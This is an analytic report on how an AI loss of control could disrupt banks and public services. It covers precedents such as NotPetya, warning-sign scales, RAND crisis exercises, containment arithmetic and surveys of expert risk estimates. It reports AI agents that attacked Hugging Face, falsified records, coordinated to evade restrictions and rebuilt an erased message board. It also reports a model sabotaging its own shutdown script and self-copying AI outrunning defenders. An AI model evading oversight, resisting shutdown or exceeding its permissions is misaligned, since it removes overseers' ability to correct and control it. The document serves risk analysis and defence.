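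The number of Costa Rican institutions affected is also a poor measure of how far one failure spread, because the attackers targeted many of them directly. The clearest knock-on effect was inside the Finance Ministry, where the loss of the tax platform put the payroll system at risk. The attacks therefore support the claim that state services can be down together for months, but they are only limited evidence that one broken service would bring down the rest.

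Costa Rica's experience also supports the security specialists' view that basic precautions matter. The country's ombudsman, the Defensoría de los Habitantes, reported that the Finance Ministry said it had been unable to get a budget for better cybersecurity in ten years. A specialist who worked on the recovery told QCostarica that outdated software made services harder to restore and that some public bodies had nobody working on security.

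### NotPetya in 2017

On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya worm began disabling computers across Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not restore the data. Its victims included government ministries, banks, the postal service and Kyiv's main airport, and staff at the Chernobyl nuclear site had to monitor radiation by hand. Many of the organisations affected early on filed their taxes with the same accounting program, so much of the economy depended on one small software supplier.

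Within hours the program had reached multinational companies through their connected offices. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost the use of computers at port terminals in several countries and put its losses at up to $300 million. The drug maker Merck and a European subsidiary of the delivery company FedEx were also badly affected. Halstead and Righetti estimate the total damage at about $10 billion. That is around six times the World Bank's figure for Costa Rica, but the damage was spread across companies in many countries.

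In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, which Russia denied. If they were right, the apparent target was Ukraine, but the program spread far beyond it and even hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. This makes NotPetya the closest real counterpart to Steinhardt's story of an AI attack that spreads past its intended target, although NotPetya did not change as it spread. Open connections are enough for a program to spread from one country's ministries to another country's ports, even if it has no intelligence or aim of its own.

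### Mythos and the NSA's classified systems

Neither precedent involved AI. The most widely repeated claim about AI and government networks came from Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, on 11 June 2026. He said General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had reported that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks.

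Warner made the remark at a hearing on AI and the economy. The official hearing page, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses from a trade association and three research organisations, and none from the NSA. His claim was therefore a second-hand account of what International Business Times' *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* describes as a private briefing. He was also arguing for stricter testing. In the fullest version of the quotation, on the blog Virtual Uncle, he adds that voluntary testing will not be enough if a company has a less ethical chief executive.

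Social media users soon turned this into news that an AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that the agency reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own networks. Shashank Joshi, whose article in The Economist had made the quotation famous, warned against reading it literally. He thought the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out such caveats.

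An anonymous US official then gave the Associated Press a narrower account, in a story WGAU carried as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The official also confirmed that the tests took place under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give selected organisations early access to find and fix flaws. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and the NSA has not published which systems it tested or how much its staff helped.

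Several security experts doubted that the result was as alarming as it sounded. In IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), Jake Williams points out that an attacker has to get onto a classified network before exploiting anything there. Adrian Sanabria says all the evidence so far shows that Mythos needs an expert's direction to find significant flaws. The Associated Press reported that more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

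Williams's objection has held up better than Sanabria's. A month later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any person directing them, and a Mythos 5 agent in the British test chose its own outside target. Neither case involved a classified network, so the difficulty of getting into one remains. But tax portals and benefits offices have much less of this protection, because the public has to be able to reach them. The letter argued against restricting Mythos, but it also implies that restricting one model would not remove the danger.

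The test is therefore reasonable evidence that AI can speed up the search for weaknesses once somebody has access to a government network. Nobody has shown publicly that Mythos could have entered those networks from outside, and the test did not measure whether Mythos could have disabled them.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and Anthropic complied by disabling the models for everyone. IANS reports that even the NSA lost access to Mythos. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) says the company restored access on 30 June, and describes officials and companies making up the rules as they went along. An agency that depended on the model for its defence would have been without it for 18 days because of its own government's order.

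### Government payments and public debt

A failure in government can also spread to the banks. A national treasury usually keeps its money at the central bank, so taxes take reserves out of commercial banks, while benefits, salaries and debt payments return them. If a treasury can collect money but cannot pay it out, it drains reserves from the banks, as Bank A did in the four-bank example. If tax collection fails as well, as in Costa Rica, the banks keep more of their reserves, but the government may have to borrow to pay its staff.

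A late payment on government bonds could do more harm, because banks treat these bonds as safe and offer them as security when they borrow. In 1979 the US Treasury was late in paying some small investors whose Treasury bills had matured, and partly blamed a breakdown in word-processing equipment. Investors would probably tolerate a short delay by a government that clearly had the money. They would have more reason to worry if the government could not say when its systems would work again.

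### A system that adapts

The Costa Rica and NotPetya attacks are a good guide to what people lose when public services stop, since a postponed operation or an unpaid salary does the same harm whatever caused it. They are a weaker guide to how long an AI-driven disruption would last. NotPetya could not respond to defenders. The criminals who attacked Costa Rica could, but they were few, and because they wanted money, they had little reason to continue after the government refused to pay.

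An AI system that was still active might undo the repairs. Suppose that each full repair takes 56 days, as the World Bank's figure for Costa Rica suggests, and that each time there is a chance p that the system immediately disrupts the service again. The expected length of the disruption is

56 / (1 − p) days.

| Chance that a repair fails | Expected duration | Cost at $30 million a day |
|---|---|---|
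| 0% | 56 days | $1.7 billion |
| 50% | 112 days | $3.4 billion |
| 80% | 280 days | $8.4 billion |

The formula assumes that engineers start over after every failure and learn nothing from it. With practice they would become faster and p would fall, but p would rise if the AI learned more from each attempt than they did. A trusted system could also raise p with no hostile aim, for instance if the AI behind the login service kept blocking the unfamiliar accounts that repair staff had to use.

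The little evidence on p comes from OpenAI, whose agents had a new message board within days of the company erasing the old one. The agents used the boards to share notes and were not fighting the engineers. A system that resisted repairs to a tax office's network might do better than those agents did, but it would also face people who knew it was there.

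## Could people stop the system and restore the networks?

To end a disruption, people have to notice that an AI system is out of control, decide what to do, halt the system and restore the networks. In 2026, noticing took the longest. OpenAI and the British AI Security Institute both acted soon after an alarm, but the alarm came after 68 days at OpenAI and about three days at the institute. Neither had to restore a payment system or a tax office, so the evidence on restoring networks comes mostly from ordinary cyberattacks and from theory.

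### Noticing

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a warning system for loss of control. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. They list seven warning signs:

- scheming, in which a system secretly pursues other aims while appearing to obey
- manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI systems to get around human control
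- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system has learned the wrong aim in training
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment while the system is in use

Researchers had already documented all seven signs, some in experiments and some in real use. The accompanying scale has five levels above a baseline of 0, which means nobody has seen any of the signs.

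| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two signs in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, concealment and measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale |

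Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not say which level the world had reached. The attack on Hugging Face five months later is hard to place on their scale. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, which suggests level 1. But they took resources without authorisation, falsified records and coordinated to get around their restrictions. Three such signs in one case are a feature of level 4. On their scale, bad behaviour appears in the laboratory before it reaches the outside world, but these agents attacked a real company during a test.

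The scale also tracks a trend across many systems, much like the British terrorism threat levels that partly inspired it, so a bank cannot use it to check whether its own AI is failing today. A pure malfunction might show none of the seven signs, and the bank would detect it sooner by counting customers whose wages have not arrived.

The problem with monitoring individual systems is false alarms. Suppose a bank's agents carry out a million tasks a month, 10 of which are dangerous. A monitor catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000. The bank then gets about 1,009 alarms a month, and fewer than 1% of them are real. Staff who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

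Outsiders have even less information. Somani and colleagues point out that detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. They recommend protected channels for AI companies' employees to report problems.

### Deciding

Even if people notice a loss of control, nobody has settled when it becomes an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in AI companies' safety frameworks. They want companies to write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

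RAND has used an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" to explore how the US government might decide what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs, each with different players, held over two months from spring 2025. The players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them very senior, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts, while only officials played in the fourth.

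The story begins after a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. The agents are spreading worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

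The players' preferred response depended on who they blamed. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and moved to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. They wanted a broad coalition, including China, against terrorists. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. A government could hardly ask China for help while mobilising against it, so a wrong guess in the first week might rule out the right response a week later.

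Some steps made sense no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating datacentres that might be compromised. Players in all four runs also wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but doubted that the government could. In two runs, some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

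The exercise is useful evidence of what officials would want to know in a crisis, but weak evidence of how well they would do, because it did not test whether their plans would work and the organisers told them who was responsible after a week. Identifying the culprit in a real attack may take longer. OpenAI apparently did not know that its own agents were responsible until three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. That delay did little harm, but a similar one between two nuclear powers could be very dangerous.

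Governments also need a rule for when a costly response is worthwhile. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, suggests acting once the damage from the AI roughly equals the damage the response would do. A result that computer scientists know as the ski-rental problem gives some support to this rule. Let C be the cost of the response and D the total damage if nobody intervenes. A government that could see the future would lose only the smaller of the two, because it would respond immediately if D were larger than C and otherwise do nothing. A government that follows the rule loses D if the damage stops before it reaches C, and

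C + C = 2C

if it does not. It never loses more than twice the minimum, however little it knows about the AI.

This guarantee fails if the response becomes more expensive while the government waits. Suppose that isolating an AI costs $10 billion on the first day, but $40 billion once it has spread and done $10 billion of damage. Waiting until then costs $50 billion in total, five times the cost of isolating it on the first day. A government should therefore act against a system that is copying itself well before the damage reaches C, even though it will know less about what it is facing.

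### Halting

How hard an AI is to halt depends mostly on where it runs and who relies on it.

| Where the AI runs | Who can halt it | Main difficulty | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's servers | The company | Noticing in time | Lost work and interrupted service for its customers |
| Many machines | Their owners, cloud companies and governments | Finding every copy | Outages for other users of the same machines and networks |
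| Inside essential services | The banks and agencies that use it | Working without it | The service itself |

If the AI runs only on one company's servers, staff can stop its runs or cut its power, as long as it cannot interfere with the switch. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments in which Palisade Research tried to shut models down mid-task. In the initial trials, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script 79 times out of 100 to keep working. Clearer instructions made sabotage less common but did not eliminate it in every model. The models could edit that script, but they could not have changed a power switch or controls on a separate computer. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building emergency brakes, but researchers do not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

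An AI that has spread over many machines can make new copies while people remove old ones. If each copy makes g new copies a day, and defenders then remove a share d of them all, the number of copies changes each day by a factor of

(1 + g)(1 − d).

The number of copies falls only if d, the share defenders remove each day, is greater than g/(1 + g), where g is the number of new copies each existing copy makes per day. If each copy makes one more a day, defenders must remove over half of them daily. If they removed 40%, the number would still grow by a fifth each day. If network restrictions cut copying to one new copy a day for every five existing ones, removing 40% would shrink the number by 28% a day and eliminate 10,000 copies in just over four weeks. This is why Gruetzemacher puts containment, which stops a system from operating and spreading freely, before the effort to eliminate it.

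An AI embedded in essential services may be hard to shut down even if its off switch works. For example, a benefits agency that no longer has the staff to assess claims by hand cannot suspend its AI without also suspending claims.

### Three extreme responses

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines the case where an AI has spread around the world and ordinary methods have failed. The AI in the study can survive without human maintainers and threatens humanity or the US government's existence, which goes well beyond anything in the 2026 incidents. Vermeer chose three responses that might work worldwide and that the United States might be able to carry out quickly on its own.

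People could try to stop the rogue AI with another AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves everywhere and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" would look for the rogue AI and delete it. Both are speculative, might not be a match for a sophisticated opponent and might get out of control themselves. Gruetzemacher adds that a hunter/killer would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. Digital vermin could cause the outages they were meant to prevent, because they would take computing power from banks and agencies too.

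**An internet shutdown.** The internet has no central switch, and many of the large network operators that carry its traffic are outside the United States. The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses is more centralised, and nine of the 12 organisations that run its main servers have their headquarters in the United States. But if those servers were shut down, local copies of the directory would keep most names working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and would probably slow traffic without stopping it. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

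**An electromagnetic pulse.** Nuclear warheads detonated high above the Earth would produce pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer assumes that each one would be strong enough over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land would then take

(0.1 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150 detonations.

Nobody knows how much damage the detonations would do to their intended targets. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the electromagnetic pulse to a tenth of its strength, so datacentres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

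Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together beforehand. These responses are even harder to justify when the AI has disrupted only banks and government networks, because financial systems depend on the internet and shutting it down would spread the outage to institutions the AI had not reached.

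### Restoring

Gruetzemacher's framework divides incidents by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. No recovery plan can help in the impossible cases, so people have to prevent them. For example, engineers could make sure that people can always shut down power stations by hand, or design robots to stop unless people regularly renew their authorisation. Neither measure requires anyone to outwit the AI, and they would make recovery possible, though extremely costly, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible.

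When recovery is possible, the right method depends on whether the AI is working against it. An accidental loss of control might come from dependence on AI, or from systems that interact too quickly for people to intervene. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, as trading halts do. If the loss of control is adversarial, meaning that the AI intentionally undermines human control, authorities should escalate step by step, from isolating particular systems to restricting networks and, as a last resort, shutting down power. They should keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

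This distinction helps with planning but may be hard to apply during an incident. The security AI in CyberChain Reaction fits both descriptions, and engineers who treated its failure as an accident might reset the system too soon. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of the framework and acknowledges that recognising the difference needs more work.

Circuit breakers also need adapting for banks. Gruetzemacher wants them to disconnect the system if the breakers themselves are compromised. That suits a nuclear reactor, which is safest when it is off. A disconnected bank leaves other banks short of money, so its circuit breaker should switch payments to a slower manual backup, such as Fedwire's.

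Before reopening a network, engineers should make sure that the AI is gone. An adversarial system might leave dormant copies that restart when the restrictions end, and even an accidental failure can recur if nobody has removed its cause. Extra checks delay reopening but can still shorten the disruption. In the earlier Costa Rican example, a repair took 56 days, and a 50% chance of failure raised the expected disruption to 112 days. If another 14 days of checks cut the chance of failure to 20%, the expected disruption would be

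(56 + 14) / (1 − 0.2) = 87.5 days.

The checks would save more than three weeks on average. Ministers who are under pressure to pay salaries might skip them anyway.

Preparation can relieve some of that pressure. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know that people will still have food, medicine and power. Players in all four RAND runs also wanted backups for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care.

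This investment could be useful even if the full scenario never happens. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life. Jackson builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected, and concludes that countries and companies that recover well could overtake rivals that adopted AI sooner. Frequent small failures would also give staff practice working without AI, as long as their employers kept the manual methods available.

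### Limits on what an AI can do

Stix and colleagues argue for limits that organisations can set today on an AI's deployment context (where and for what purpose people use it), its tools and its permissions. A bank could apply all three to an AI that freezes accounts suspected of fraud.

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | The AI covers personal accounts, but not those of employers, hospitals or other banks |
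| Tools | It can read transactions and request a freeze, but cannot reach staff logins, email or its own code |
| Permissions | It can freeze up to 200 accounts an hour for 24 hours each, and a person must approve anything more |

However badly the AI fails, it can never have more than

200 × 24 = 4,800 accounts

frozen at once without a person's approval. That is 0.24% of the total. With no limit, one error could freeze all two million. The cap works only if separate software enforces it. The limit on tools also prevents a lockout like the one in CyberChain Reaction.

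If fraudsters attack 1,000 accounts an hour and the cap lets the AI freeze only 200, staff must review the other 800. At five minutes each, that takes about 67 people working without a break. A bank without that many reviewers must let some fraud through or raise the cap, and managers who raise it in an emergency may forget to lower it.

Limits on tools can also leave gaps, as happened with OpenAI's software-package service, so a bank has to test what else each permitted tool makes possible. Many companies may not be ready to do this. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had mature governance for autonomous agents.

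### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to be transparent and reduce risks. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, roughly what the World Bank estimates the 2022 attacks cost Costa Rica.

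The summer's incidents were the first test of these powers, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

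The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers such tests, the Act does not apply at the stage when agents have most often attacked outsiders.

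California's Senate Bill 53 already covers loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a bipartisan US Senate bill from September 2025 under which the Department of Energy might evaluate loss-of-control scenarios. The bill defines these broadly enough to include any case in which a system acts against instructions or beyond its intended scope.

*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Representative Lieu, 2026), an article on the US congressman's website, calls for a kill switch and says that a person who had done what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. A legal duty to build kill switches would help most while an AI is still on its developer's servers. It would help much less once copies were running on other people's machines, or once a bank could no longer make payments without the AI.

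## How analysts estimate severity and likelihood

Whether a kill switch or a second payment system is worth its price depends on how much damage it would prevent and how likely that damage is. Researchers have estimated the dollar cost of several loss-of-control scenarios, including one in which an AI paralyses banks and public services. But most published probabilities are for much broader events, such as human extinction or any AI catastrophe before 2030.

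### Twelve scenarios with a price

Stix and colleagues searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause an outcome. They kept the passages that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control, taken from the EU Code, a US Senate bill and two international reports. Of the 40 scenarios that remained, only 12 were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate the economic damage.

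Stix and colleagues sorted 12 scenarios into three categories. Deviation covers events that do some harm but are easy to contain and cost less than about $1.4 billion. Bounded loss of control covers events above that threshold that people could eventually contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control covers permanent events of the greatest severity, such as extinction. Stix and colleagues based the threshold on a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost $1 billion or more, and adjusted that figure for inflation. Eight of the scenarios were bounded, four were strict and none was a deviation. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes the taxonomy as "approximate rather than numerically sharp".

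To plot events of such different sizes together, the researchers turned dollars into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

A loss of $1 has a severity score of 0, and a loss of $550 trillion, slightly more than the estimated cost of human extinction, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. In one real case, an OpenAI agent that was supposed only to find the cheapest eggs bought a dozen for $31, which would score 10.

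| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI steals from financial systems | The "billions" in the story | $3 billion | 64 |
| Email assistant makes people anxious | A year's treatment for extra anxiety disorders | $6.3 billion | 66 |
| AI-run grids impose blackouts | Value of three months' undelivered electricity | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| AI drones start a US–China conflict | Forecasts for a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
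| CyberChain Reaction | Two hurricanes | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| People shut down the production web | The Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| Deadlier AI-made pandemic | The Black Death | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Value of lives and of the world's wealth | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

Two of these scenarios directly involve banks. In one, an AI quietly steals money, and in the other, it paralyses the networks. The paralysis costs about 4,400 times as much as the theft, but their scores differ by only 25 points.

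The table also has no entries between $6.3 billion and $2.26 trillion. NotPetya, at about $10 billion, falls in this gap, as does Halstead and Righetti's $100 billion figure for a worst-case computer worm. The scenarios that researchers have described in enough detail to estimate a cost therefore omit the range where the next serious incident seems most likely to fall.

### Two hurricanes

In CyberChain Reaction, a security AI locks out its administrators across the country. Stix and colleagues estimated the scenario's cost from two storms that had closed ports and disrupted health care and electricity.

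Hurricane Sandy struck New York and New Jersey in 2012 and also closed the New York Stock Exchange. If it had hit the entire United States as hard as it hit the 22 million people affected in those two states, they estimate that it would have cost $1.28 trillion. Hurricane Maria did about $90 billion of damage to Puerto Rico in 2017, or 87% of the island's GDP for that year. Applying the same percentage to US GDP of $29.18 trillion gives $25.4 trillion. The average of the two is

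(1.28 + 25.4) / 2 ≈ $13.3 trillion,

and log₁₀(1.33 × 10¹³) is 13.12, so the score is 100 × 13.12 / 14.74 ≈ 89.

A hurricane is a doubtful model for this scenario because much of its cost comes from rebuilding houses, roads and power lines, which the security AI leaves intact. The United States produces about $80 billion of goods and services a day, so a loss of $13.3 trillion equals five and a half months of the country's output. An outage that halved output for 56 days, the duration the World Bank gives for Costa Rica, would cost about $2.2 trillion.

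Costa Rica may be a better comparison, since the attackers there disabled state services without destroying buildings. The World Bank estimated the damage at 2.3% of GDP, which for the United States would be about $670 billion. That figure is probably too low for CyberChain Reaction, because Costa Rica's banks and most of its private companies kept working.

Scaling up a regional disaster to the whole country can overestimate or underestimate the damage. Puerto Rico is poorer than the mainland, so the same damage is a larger share of its economy. Hurricane Maria cost roughly $27,000 for each of the island's 3.3 million people, and the same amount for each of 340 million Americans would come to about $9 trillion, not $25.4 trillion. But Puerto Rico could get engineers, fuel and money from the mainland. If every state were paralysed at once, no unaffected part of the country could send help,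 and the damage could grow faster than the population.

The average depends mostly on the Maria estimate of $25.4 trillion, which is about 20 times the other estimate of $1.28 trillion. The geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal ratios, is only $5.7 trillion. Stix and colleagues report a 50% confidence interval, but with just two estimates, their formula uses the estimates themselves as the ends of the interval, as though the storms were random samples of what the scenario might cost. They call their estimates for several scenarios conservative and acknowledge that economic impact may not be the perfect measure.

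These objections matter a great deal for the dollar figure, but they do not change the category. Even $670 billion is almost 500 times the lower limit for bounded loss of control and would still score 80.

### One number for two things

The graph of these scenarios has one axis for severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and one for persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both because the scenarios rarely included enough detail about persistence for a separate estimate. They argue that the two are nearly equivalent for these 12 cases, since an event that is harder to stop usually does more damage.

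As a result, every point lies on the diagonal, and the second axis adds no information. The email assistant and the theft have almost the same persistence score, although it takes years for everyone to notice what the assistant is doing. OpenAI's agents would score low on both axes because they did little damage, even though they evaded their restrictions for weeks.

The shared number also conflicts with the definition of persistence, which excludes repairs. If a bank disconnects a faulty AI at once but takes a week to rebuild its records, persistence should be low, but the cost of that week raises it. A graph that showed persistence as the hours until people regain control would be more useful to banks, because they could tell which failures require better backups and which require a better off switch.

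### Where a catastrophe begins

California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Developers must also report any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, regardless of the financial loss.

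| Threshold or event | Amount | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 US assessment, attack on physical infrastructure | $100 million | 54 |
| Senate Bill 53, property damage | $1 billion | 61 |
| Lower limit of bounded loss of control | $1.4 billion | 62 |
| Costa Rica, 2022 | $1.6 billion | 62 |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | 68 |
| GovAI's test for a catastrophic cyberattack | $100 billion | 75 |
| Lloyd's attack on a payment system | $3.5 trillion | 85 |

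The $1 billion threshold in the California law and Apollo's $1.4 billion limit cover different kinds of losses. If a failed payment system cut US output by 5% for three days, the loss would be about $12 billion, far above Apollo's limit. Almost none of that would be property damage in the ordinary sense, so it is debatable whether the law's financial threshold would apply. The law could still cover the incident if the outage led to a hospital patient's injury and people had also lost control of the model.

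Fixed dollar thresholds also suit some countries better than others. The 2022 attacks on Costa Rica cost the country 2.3% of its GDP, yet they barely exceed the $1.4 billion threshold, which is about 0.005% of US GDP. A small country that wants to know whether an event would overwhelm its government needs a threshold set as a share of its own GDP.

### Asking experts

Stix and colleagues deliberately give no probabilities for their scenarios. The most common way to estimate such probabilities is to ask experts.

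In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists took part in up to three rounds on 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only the kinds they knew about. For each kind of risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The top level included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or equally serious damage to things like democracy.

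On average, the experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations continued as they were, and 9% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. For "dangerous capabilities", which includes misuse and accidents as well as misaligned systems, the estimates were 21.5% and 12%. The experts also rated finance and national security among the most vulnerable sectors.

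It would be a mistake to read the 17% as the chance that an AI disrupts banks and government networks. It covers every kind of catastrophic harm from misalignment, while leaving out pure malfunctions. Nor can anyone simply combine the 24 risks. Eighteen of them had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new precautions, and the other six had at least 5%. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least

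1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 89%.

If the risks were different descriptions of the same few events, the combined probability could be little more than 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated.

They also warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with a good record do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they defined catastrophe more strictly. One tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths. An event that kills 800 million people should be much less likely than one that costs $100 billion, so the figures may conflict less than they seem to.

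| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in AI risk, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from misalignment by 2030 | 17%, or 9% with precautions |
| Forecasters in tournaments | AI catastrophe by 2030, strictly defined | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | The same, if AI development is "unimpeded" | Median about 50% |

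The last two rows come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, which probably explains much of the difference. Among the researchers, a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16% while the median was 5%, so a newspaper could accurately report either figure.

Survey results also depend on how organisers put the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey of researchers, while the project's lead defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded from the answers that existential threat was not a major concern, as Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential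 threat of AI?* reports. Both results can be right, because a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked but worry more about problems that are already happening.

### What national security officials will accept

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners in the United States. They took their approach from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and decide whether to go ahead. The survey compared each respondent's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe with the highest risk they would accept to keep America's lead in AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of respondents put the risk at or above their limit.

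That result measures how many officials find the risk unacceptable, but not how large they think it is. An official who expects a 1% chance of catastrophe and would accept only 0.1% counts the same as one who expects 50% and would accept only 40%. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, gives a better idea of how large officials think the risk is, reporting that dozens of respondents put the risk of losing control at 10% or higher.

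In an interview in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the survey's lead author also said that respondents were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years". This statement and the 10% chance of losing control may refer to different events, which would explain why they seem inconsistent. The EU defines loss of control far more broadly than the International AI Safety Report does, so a survey that doesn't define the term can produce widely varying estimates.

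The survey closed before the attack on Hugging Face became public, and its lead author expects the incidents would have changed the answers. The Delphi study is even older than the survey. Individual researchers have since given stark warnings. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon permanently lose control of AI, with catastrophic results. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports another such estimate.

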